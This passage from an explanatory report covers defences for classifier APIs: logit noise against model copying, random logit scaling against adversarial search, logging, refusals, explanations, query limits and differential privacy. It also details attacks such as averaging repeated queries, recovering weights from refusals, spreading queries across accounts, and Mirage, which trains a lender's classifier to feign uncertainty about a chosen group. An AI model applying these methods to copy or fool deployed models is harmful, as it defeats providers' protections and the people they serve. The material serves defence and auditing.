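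Liao and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who trains on noisy answers or averages the answers to repeated queries. Noise of this size makes the returned numbers mostly meaningless to callers. If the true gap between the two logits is 5, the wrong class has the higher noisy logit 36% of the time, which contradicts the returned label.

### Noise against copying

Noise can also make returned probabilities less useful for training a surrogate. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced prediction poisoning in 2020, which uses noise designed to damage that training as much as possible. Wang and colleagues describe the method as steering the surrogate's gradient, the direction in which each training step moves its weights, while limiting the harm to honest users. For example, a service could return "billing 0.60, sales 0.36, technical 0.04" for the customer-service message. The label is still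 right, but a surrogate trained on the vector learns that the message resembles a sales enquiry. If the noise leaves the labels unchanged, an attacker can train on the labels alone, but needs more queries.

Simpler changes to the returned probabilities have worked poorly against copying. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) tested defences for text classifiers built on the language model BERT. On a news classifier, softening the probabilities with a temperature of 5 gave the attacker a better copy than the original probabilities did. Random noise stopped the copying only when it also severely reduced the service's own accuracy.

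Wang and colleagues accept this loss of accuracy and try to control it. Their method, Caliber, published in August 2026, is for accounts that a provider suspects of copying but isn't sure enough to block. Other customers get normal answers. Caliber adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every logit and takes the label from the noisy logits. If σ is 1, the customer-service message, whose logits are 4, 2 and 1, would keep the label "billing" about 91% of the time.

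The same σ can be harmless to one model and ruinous to another, because some networks produce logits with gaps ten times as large as others do. Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to S, the median gap between the top two logits on a set of validation examples:

v = σ² / S²

It also puts accuracy on a common scale, on which 1 is the model's normal accuracy, A₀, and 0 is guessing among K classes:

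u = (A − 1/K) / (A₀ − 1/K)

On these scales, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every model tested:

u = c + (1 − c) / [1 + (v/v₅₀)^k]

The provider finds c, v₅₀ and k by adding simulated noise to saved logits and fitting the curve to the resulting accuracies. The number c is the level at which the curve flattens out, v₅₀ is the noise that takes it halfway there, and k is its steepness. Solving for v gives the noise needed for any target:

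v = v₅₀ × [(1 − u) / (u − c)]^(1/k)

Suppose a four-class model has 90% accuracy, a median gap of 4, and a fitted curve with c = 0, v₅₀ = 1 and k = 2. To reduce its accuracy to 80%, the provider calculates u = (0.80 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.846. This gives v = 0.426, so σ = 4 × √0.426 ≈ 2.6.

Caliber came close to its targets when Wang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model. The average relative error was 1.4% for eight language models answering multiple-choice questions, 1.1% for 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, and 0.6% for a model that processes both images and text. A provider can save work by fitting one curve per task and measuring only S for each new model, but the average error then rises to between 3.7% and 8.8%.

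### How much worse the copies were

Wang and colleagues then trained surrogates on the noisy answers. The attacker sent 25,000 images to the image service, a network that classifies CIFAR-100 photographs. The attacker also sent 12,042 questions to the language service, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used the answers to improve smaller models from the same family. The column headings give the share of the service's normal accuracy that the provider chose to keep.

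| Model | Accuracy before copying | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image service** | | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Surrogate, ResNet-56 | none | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Surrogate, VGG-16 | none | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |
| **Language service** | | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Surrogate, 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
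| Surrogate, 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

Mild noise gave almost no protection. When the noise preserved 95% of accuracy, two of the four surrogates in the table performed as well as those trained on clean answers. When it preserved 75%, the larger language surrogate ended up worse than it started, but the smaller one still improved by 2.3 percentage points.

The image surrogates at this setting were more accurate than the answers they learned from, because training on many different inputs averages out part of the noise. This recovered about 40% of the accuracy the noise had removed.

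This protection harms honest customers whom the provider flags by mistake. At the strongest setting, the language service answered 53.1% of questions correctly, while the 3-billion-parameter model that the attacker started with answered 64.2% correctly. Wang and colleagues recommend giving customers a way to appeal and keeping the noise out of safety-critical services. They also note that callers who use the full vector notice the noise at much milder settings than callers who read only the label.

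### Averaging repeated answers

Random noise has an average of zero, so an attacker can reduce it by sending the same input several times and averaging the logits. If each answer has fresh noise, averaging M answers divides the variance by M. In the four-class example, averaging four answers reduces the standard deviation from 2.6 to 1.3, and the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 89.3%, almost the original 90%.

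Wang and colleagues tried this on the image service while keeping 75% of its accuracy. In this test, a surrogate trained on clean answers reached 60.5%.

| Answers averaged per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

Averaging 16 answers removed nearly all the protection, but it required the attacker to send 400,000 queries instead of 25,000. At 10 cents per million tokens, 400,000 queries of 100 tokens each would cost only $4, so requiring more queries mainly helps a provider that monitors or limits them.

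The provider can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise with exact repeats by calculating the noise from the input, as MemGuard does. Every repeat then returns the same noisy answer, and 16 repeats gave a surrogate with an accuracy of only 50.3%. The attacker can still reword a message or alter an image slightly, get new noise for each version, and average those answers.

Noise has a similar effect when the API returns only labels, because it makes some of the labels wrong. In another test, noise reduced the accuracy of the returned labels to about 47% and the surrogate's accuracy to 44.9%. The attacker raised the surrogate's accuracy to 56.0% by sending each image 64 times and taking the most common label.

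Wang and colleagues proved that, with fresh noise, an attacker needs at least v/w queries to reduce the noise on one input from v to a lower level w, however the answers are combined. This bound covers only part of the attack, because an attacker who wants a surrogate can learn from many inputs at once without clean logits for any particular one. The researchers say that a lower bound on the number of queries needed to copy the whole model "remains open". The figure of 16 times as many queries was measured in one experiment, and a better attack might need fewer.

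### Noise against search

Random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, is meant to mislead an attacker who uses probabilities to search for a misclassified input. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number m, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/m and leaves the label unchanged.

The two-feature classifier shows how this misleads a search. The input (1, 0) has log-odds of 2.5 for "yes", and an attacker who wants "no" tries (1.1, 0.1), which raises them to 2.6. If m happens to be 3 for the first query and 1.5 for the second, the attacker sees the log-odds fall from 7.5 to 3.9 and wrongly concludes that the step helped.

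Dashtbani and colleagues drew m from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000, with every value equally likely. The table shows how often three attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier within 10,000 queries, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. NES is Ilyas and colleagues' gradient-estimating attack, and SignHunter works out only whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
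|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% |

These figures come from 1,000 images. On the full set of 10,000, Square Attack succeeded more often, on 69.3% of images with the narrow range and 53.0% with the wide one.

The wide range works largely by turning the service into a label-only API. For the customer-service message, whose top two logits are 2 apart, more than 99% of the possible multipliers make the top probability exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The calibration results also show this effect. The classifier was wrong on 4.47% of test images, so returning 100% confidence every time would give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.47%. The measured ECE was 4.47% to 4.48% with the wide range and 2.68% without the defence.

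With the narrow range, the average ECE was 4.0%, but individual answers can still be badly misleading. The customer-service message has a true probability of 0.84, so a caller with a threshold of 0.95 should send it to a person. About 89% of the multipliers between 0.5 and 10 raise that probability above 0.95, so the caller's gate would usually let the message through. The operator's own gate doesn't have this problem if it uses the original logits. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend the defence for services where the label matters more than the confidence.

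Averaging repeated answers also weakens the protection from this noise. In a test with 1,000 search steps and the narrow range, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.5% with one answer per step to 55.5% with the average of ten. In a separate test that averaged 100 answers per step, the success rate was 74.1% with the narrow range and about the same, 73.2%, with the wide range.

An attacker who sees three or more classes may not need to average. For the customer-service message, ln(p₁/p₂) is 2m and ln(p₁/p₃) is 3m, so dividing the first by the second gives 2/3 for any m. This ratio falls to zero as the probability of "technical" approaches that of "billing", so an attacker could use it to guide the search. The method requires enough decimal places, and it fails when the probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0. Dashtbani and colleagues' tests of adaptive attackers covered only averaging.

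Defences without randomness are also vulnerable, because an attacker can learn their pattern. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers adjusts the logits so that the score an attacker follows rises and falls in waves, which traps the search in a dip. Dashtbani and colleagues bypassed it by reversing the direction of the search after every ten failed steps. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

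As noted earlier, random logit scaling offers no protection against a search that uses only labels.

### Comparison of formats

| Format | What it protects | Known answer | Cost to callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three decimal places | Makes copies of small models less exact, especially decision trees | Find the inputs where the rounded answer changes | Small, unless they need a threshold above 0.99 |
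| Coarse bands | Hide small changes during a search | Find the edges of the bands | They can't choose their own threshold |
| Top few classes | Hide the less likely classes and slow a search for a particular label | Use the top probability | They can't recalibrate exactly or allow for unequal error costs |
| MemGuard | Misleads membership attacks that read only the probabilities | Use mistakes or other label-only evidence | Labels stay the same, but probabilities can change a lot |
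| Gaussian noise on logits and loss | Weakens membership attacks that use both | Label-only evidence; nobody has tested averaging | Labels stay the same, but the numbers may contradict them |
| Prediction poisoning | Misleads the training of a surrogate | Train on the labels | Probabilities are wrong, up to a set limit |
| Caliber | Makes surrogates less accurate | Average the answers to repeated or reworded inputs | Flagged accounts get more wrong labels |
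| Random logit scaling | Misleads searches that use probabilities | Search with labels, or average repeated answers | Labels stay the same, but confidence is unreliable |

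## How are these controls run together in a live service?

A live service can keep the classifier's exact scores internal, then calibrate them, apply a confidence gate, log the result and return only what the caller needs. Callers can still learn something from refusals and explanations, and thresholds go out of date as traffic and models change. The operator can also misuse the gate, for example by training the classifier to report low confidence for people the operator would rather not serve.

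### One request from start to finish

Suppose the customer-service company has fitted a temperature of 2 and set a threshold of 0.95. A customer writes about a double charge, and the classifier gives "billing", "technical" and "sales" the logits 9, 2 and 1. The service handles the request in six steps:

1. It identifies the account and counts the request against that account's limit.
2. It compares the highest logit with the normal range for its class.
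3. It divides the logits by 2 and applies softmax, which gives probabilities of 0.954, 0.029 and 0.017.
4. It compares 0.954 with the threshold and accepts the answer.
5. It logs the input, the logits, the probabilities, the decision, the threshold and the model version.
6. It returns the word "billing".

The earlier message with logits of 4, 2 and 1 has a calibrated top probability of 0.63, so it goes to a person. The service reduces the detail in its output only in the last step, because rounding to two decimal places before applying the gate would turn a probability of 0.946 into 0.95 and let the answer pass.

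| Who | What they need | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The gate | The calibrated top probability, unrounded | Comparing it with the threshold |
| Engineers | Logits, and correct labels from reviewers | Refitting the temperature and resetting the threshold |
| Security staff | Inputs, scores, accounts and times | Finding attacks that take many queries |
| A caller that acts on every answer | The label | Routing the message |
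| A caller with its own gate | Probabilities, rounded as far as its threshold allows | Choosing which answers to act on |

### Who can read the logs

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends logging a deployed model's inputs and outputs. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software security non-profit, also recommends recording the model version, the time, the session and any warning signals. Such a log contains everything the API withholds. A thief who copies 100,000 entries can train a surrogate on them without sending any queries. If the classifier is a logistic regression, a few dozen entries may be enough to calculate its weights.

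Stored explanations carry a similar risk. *SoK*, the 2026 review of attacks that use explanations, describes an attacker who first sends a service many inputs to learn how features relate to the explanations it returns. The attacker then obtains another customer's stored explanation and infers that customer's private features from it. Researchers demonstrated this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and the customer's record didn't have to be in the training data. Limits on API queries don't protect stored explanations, so the review recommends encrypting them, restricting access to staff who need it, limiting how long the operator keeps them, and recording who opens them. The same measures suit logged scores.

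Operators may not be able to delete everything quickly. OWASP notes that they are expected to keep records for years under regulations such as the EU's AI Act. An operator could keep exact scores only until engineers have finished with them, then store rounded ones. OWASP also suggests signing the input, output and model version together in each log entry, so that later changes are detectable.

### What a refusal reveals

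Even if an API returns no probabilities, a caller who sees a refusal learns that the top probability was below the threshold. This can give an attacker information that labels alone don't. For example, the section on model copying describes a two-feature classifier with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. An attacker who sees only its labels can learn only where its log-odds are zero, and so can't distinguish it from a classifier with all three numbers ten times as large, which has the same boundary.

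With a threshold of 0.95, the service answers "yes" when the log-odds are at least 2.94, answers "no" when they are at most −2.94, and refuses in between. If the attacker keeps the second feature at 0, the service refuses when the first feature is between about −1.72 and about 1.22. The log-odds rise by 5.89 over this distance of 2.94, so the first weight is 2.0. An attacker who knows the threshold can find the other weight and the bias in the same way, and can then calculate every probability the API withholds.

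Refusals also help attackers with membership inference. When the gate lets through a correct label for a record, the attacker learns that the probability of that class is above the gate's threshold, so a simple threshold attack needs only one query. Attackers can also use refusals to guide a search for misclassified inputs.

An operator could hide the classifier's refusals by replying "received" to every request and delivering all decisions later, whether it or a person made them. This might suit insurance claims, but a shop can't wait hours to learn whether a card payment has gone through.

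### Explanations as a second channel

Some services explain an answer by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it most. *SoK* describes a membership attack that uses these highlights. The attacker gradually alters the most or least influential parts of an image and records how the classifier's confidence falls. This pattern tends to differ between training images and new ones. In a typical test on CIFAR-100 photographs, the attack's AUROC was 0.915 to 0.931, depending on the kind of explanation. When the service protected its probabilities with MemGuard, the AUROC was still 0.872 to 0.885, because MemGuard doesn't change the explanations.

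Explanations account for only part of this success. A version of the attack that divided images into segments and altered them without using explanations also did much better than older attacks. Few individuals were at high risk. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on the undefended service found 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images.

Another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, tells a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income $3,000 higher. This gives someone trying to copy the model two similar records on opposite sides of its decision boundary. One attack in the review used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to train a surrogate that agreed with the original model on about 93% of records in an income dataset. Counterfactuals are less consistent at revealing whether a record was in the training data. An attack based on the distance between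 a record and its counterfactual had an AUROC of 0.679 on one credit dataset but performed close to chance in several other tests.

Turning explanations off is only a partial defence, because an attacker can train a surrogate model and compute explanations from it. Altering the service's explanations has had mixed results. In one study, clipping, masking and noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. In another, small changes to the explanations altered the accuracy of stolen copies of the model by less than one percentage point. Tests of these defences should cover everything the service returns, since an attacker can combine explanations with labels and probabilities.

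### Query limits and unusual use

OWASP recommends limiting how often each account can query a model and capping the total across all accounts. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. The best label-only search described earlier needed a median of 36 queries, so it would typically take about 36 minutes under the same limit. OWASP estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model needs thousands of queries to fool it, which is too high for some image classifiers.

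An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. With 100 accounts, the 10,000 queries take 100 minutes. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer. A cap on total queries across all accounts would slow such a campaign but would also turn away honest customers during it. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to open, for example with identity checks, and MITRE advises operators to watch for account rotation and stolen credentials.

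Operators monitor for patterns across queries. According to OWASP, a series of nearly identical inputs with rising confidence can indicate that someone is searching for an input the model misclassifies, while inputs that look random or evenly cover the range of possible inputs can indicate an attempt to copy the model. An operator that keeps exact scores can see the confidence rise even when its API returns only labels.

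Attackers can hide a search by mixing it with ordinary requests, so OWASP advises comparing each input with many earlier ones. To find a search spread over several accounts, the operator must compare inputs across accounts, which takes more computation and produces more chance matches. Some honest customers will also look suspicious, especially those who test a model systematically before relying on it.

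Logs can reveal attacks that involve no search. MITRE describes a 2022 incident in which the logs of a commercial phishing-website detector contained pages with brand logos altered by hand. The logos fooled the part that recognises brands by appearance, but other parts still flagged the pages.

### Watching for drift

An operator can measure the share of inputs the gate stops each day without knowing any correct answers. If attacks are rare, this share is close to the clean alarm rate. A rise from 5% to 9% might come from a new group of customers, a faulty camera or an attempt to flood the reviewers. A steady rate is only weak reassurance, because the classifier may be giving confident wrong answers to a new kind of input.

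Reviewers normally see only the inputs that the gate stops, so they also need a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose the selective risk was 1% when the operator set the threshold, and reviewers check 500 accepted answers a week. If the risk hasn't changed, they should find about five errors a week, and 12 or more in only about one week in 200. A result that high is therefore a good reason to recalibrate.

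### Changing the model without changing the alarm rate

A new version of a classifier can produce scores on a different scale, which makes old thresholds too strict or too loose. Cisco, which sells detectors for attacks on AI systems, has published its method for preventing this. If a customer chooses a setting that flags about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, an update shouldn't change that rate to 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

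For each new version, Cisco runs the detector on harmless requests and fits a function that converts raw scores to a fixed scale, where each value corresponds to a particular false alarm rate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 harmless requests scores above 0.92 on the old version and above 0.97 on the new one. The two versions' functions convert these raw scores to the same value, so a customer's rule such as "block at 0.50" keeps the same false alarm rate.

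The method doesn't use examples of attacks, because attackers change tactics and past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. A converted score of 0.50 is therefore not a 50% probability of an attack, so an operator can't use it in Chow's rule.

Low false alarm rates require a lot of data. Cisco's rule of thumb is that measuring a rate p to within half its value, with 95% confidence, takes about

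16 / p

harmless requests. That is 16,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 160,000 for 1 in 10,000. Both samples should contain about 16 false alarms, and chance alone will usually put the actual count between 8 and 24.

Cisco tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card transactions and reports that it is very accurate as long as harmless traffic stays about the same. Operators still have to monitor drift and check how many attacks each version catches, since a new version could have the same false alarm rate but miss more attacks. Customers of a hosted model may not hear about an update, so they can send the same test inputs at regular intervals and reset their thresholds if the scores change.

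### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data even if the service returns every probability in full. During training, the developer limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the strength of the guarantee. For any membership attack on the finished model,

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

where TPR and FPR have the same meanings as in the section on training data. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, LiRA found 8.4% at that rate.

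*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the guarantee still holds after any further processing of the output. An attacker can't weaken it by averaging answers or combining them with explanations. However, the guarantee covers only the training records, so it doesn't protect the inputs that customers send or stop anyone from copying the model.

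The main drawback is lower accuracy. A small ε requires a lot of noise, so developers often choose a large one. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 data. At that value, e^ε is more than 300 million, which is too large for the formula to rule out any attack. Real attacks may succeed far less often than the formula allows, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the leakage as well. A developer can plant artificial records in the training data and test whether the model's outputs reveal them.

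### What official guidance recommends

MITRE and OWASP both advise operators to return less detail. MITRE's July 2026 release recommends limiting outputs to what the application requires, which may mean withholding or rounding confidence scores, logits and class rankings. Honest callers lose nothing if they never use the withheld numbers. OWASP recommends rounding confidence, replacing it with coarse ranges or removing it. It makes an exception for uses such as medical decision support, where people need to know how certain an answer is, but even there it advises giving no more detail than necessary. Decision models fit this exception, because customers buy them for their probabilities. OWASP warns that hiding confidence doesn't prevent label-only membership inference and is fragile as the only defence against misclassified inputs, which is consistent with the experiments described earlier.

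NIST and the research organisation RAND emphasise other controls. In NIST's advice on privacy attacks, Vassilev and colleagues recommend differential privacy and don't discuss rounding or withholding probabilities. They list query limits and the detection of suspicious queries as defences against copying, but warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* for running AI systems include a separate access token for each application, the minimum necessary privileges, monitoring for attempts to copy the model and regular audits of how people use its interface. RAND's controls don't limit how detailed the outputs can be.

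### Refusals that only look cautious

The controls described so far assume an honest operator. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could bring an investigation for discrimination, so the lender trains its classifier to be uncertain about them and sends them through a slow, demanding review, which many abandon. The lender's records show few rejections, and an applicant who sees no probabilities has little to challenge.

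The researchers built such an attack, called Mirage. It trains the classifier normally on most people. For the chosen group, it trains towards a nearly even set of probabilities in which the correct class gets

ε + (1 − ε) / C

and each of the other classes gets (1 − ε) / C. Here C is the number of classes and ε is a small number that the operator chooses, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. With two classes and an ε of 0.2, the correct class gets 0.60 and the other 0.40. The label stays right, but a gate with a threshold of 0.95 refuses to act on it. The table shows three of the tests.

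| Task | Group made uncertain | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, borrowing for home improvement | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9%, 2.9% |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7%, 17.3% |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the attack, but a calibration check exposes it because the classifier is right about the group much more often than its stated probabilities imply. In the loan test, it classified 93.7% of the people in the group correctly.

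The auditor can't simply ask the lender for its probabilities, since the lender could invent them, and the lender may not want to hand over its model. Confidential Guardian solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else:

1. The lender commits to its model, which prevents it from substituting another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference records with known correct answers.
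3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the probabilities came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the answers into bins by top probability and compares each bin's average probability with its share of right answers.
5. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below a limit set in advance.

The proof takes 0.42 seconds per record for the loan model, so an audit with 1,000 records takes seven minutes. For the photograph model it takes 333 seconds per record, or nearly four days for 1,000, and the two sides have to exchange more than a terabyte of data.

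The audit works only if the reference records include enough people from the group that the lender has targeted. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the reference set. A failed audit also doesn't prove dishonesty, because a classifier can be underconfident without anyone having tampered with it. ConvNeXt, the accurate but underconfident image classifier described earlier, could fail for this reason. The researchers therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

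A lender could also leave its model unchanged and send chosen applicants to review regardless of their scores. A calibration audit wouldn't detect this. An investigator would have to compare the logged refusals with the logged probabilities and look for applicants who were refused despite scoring above the threshold.
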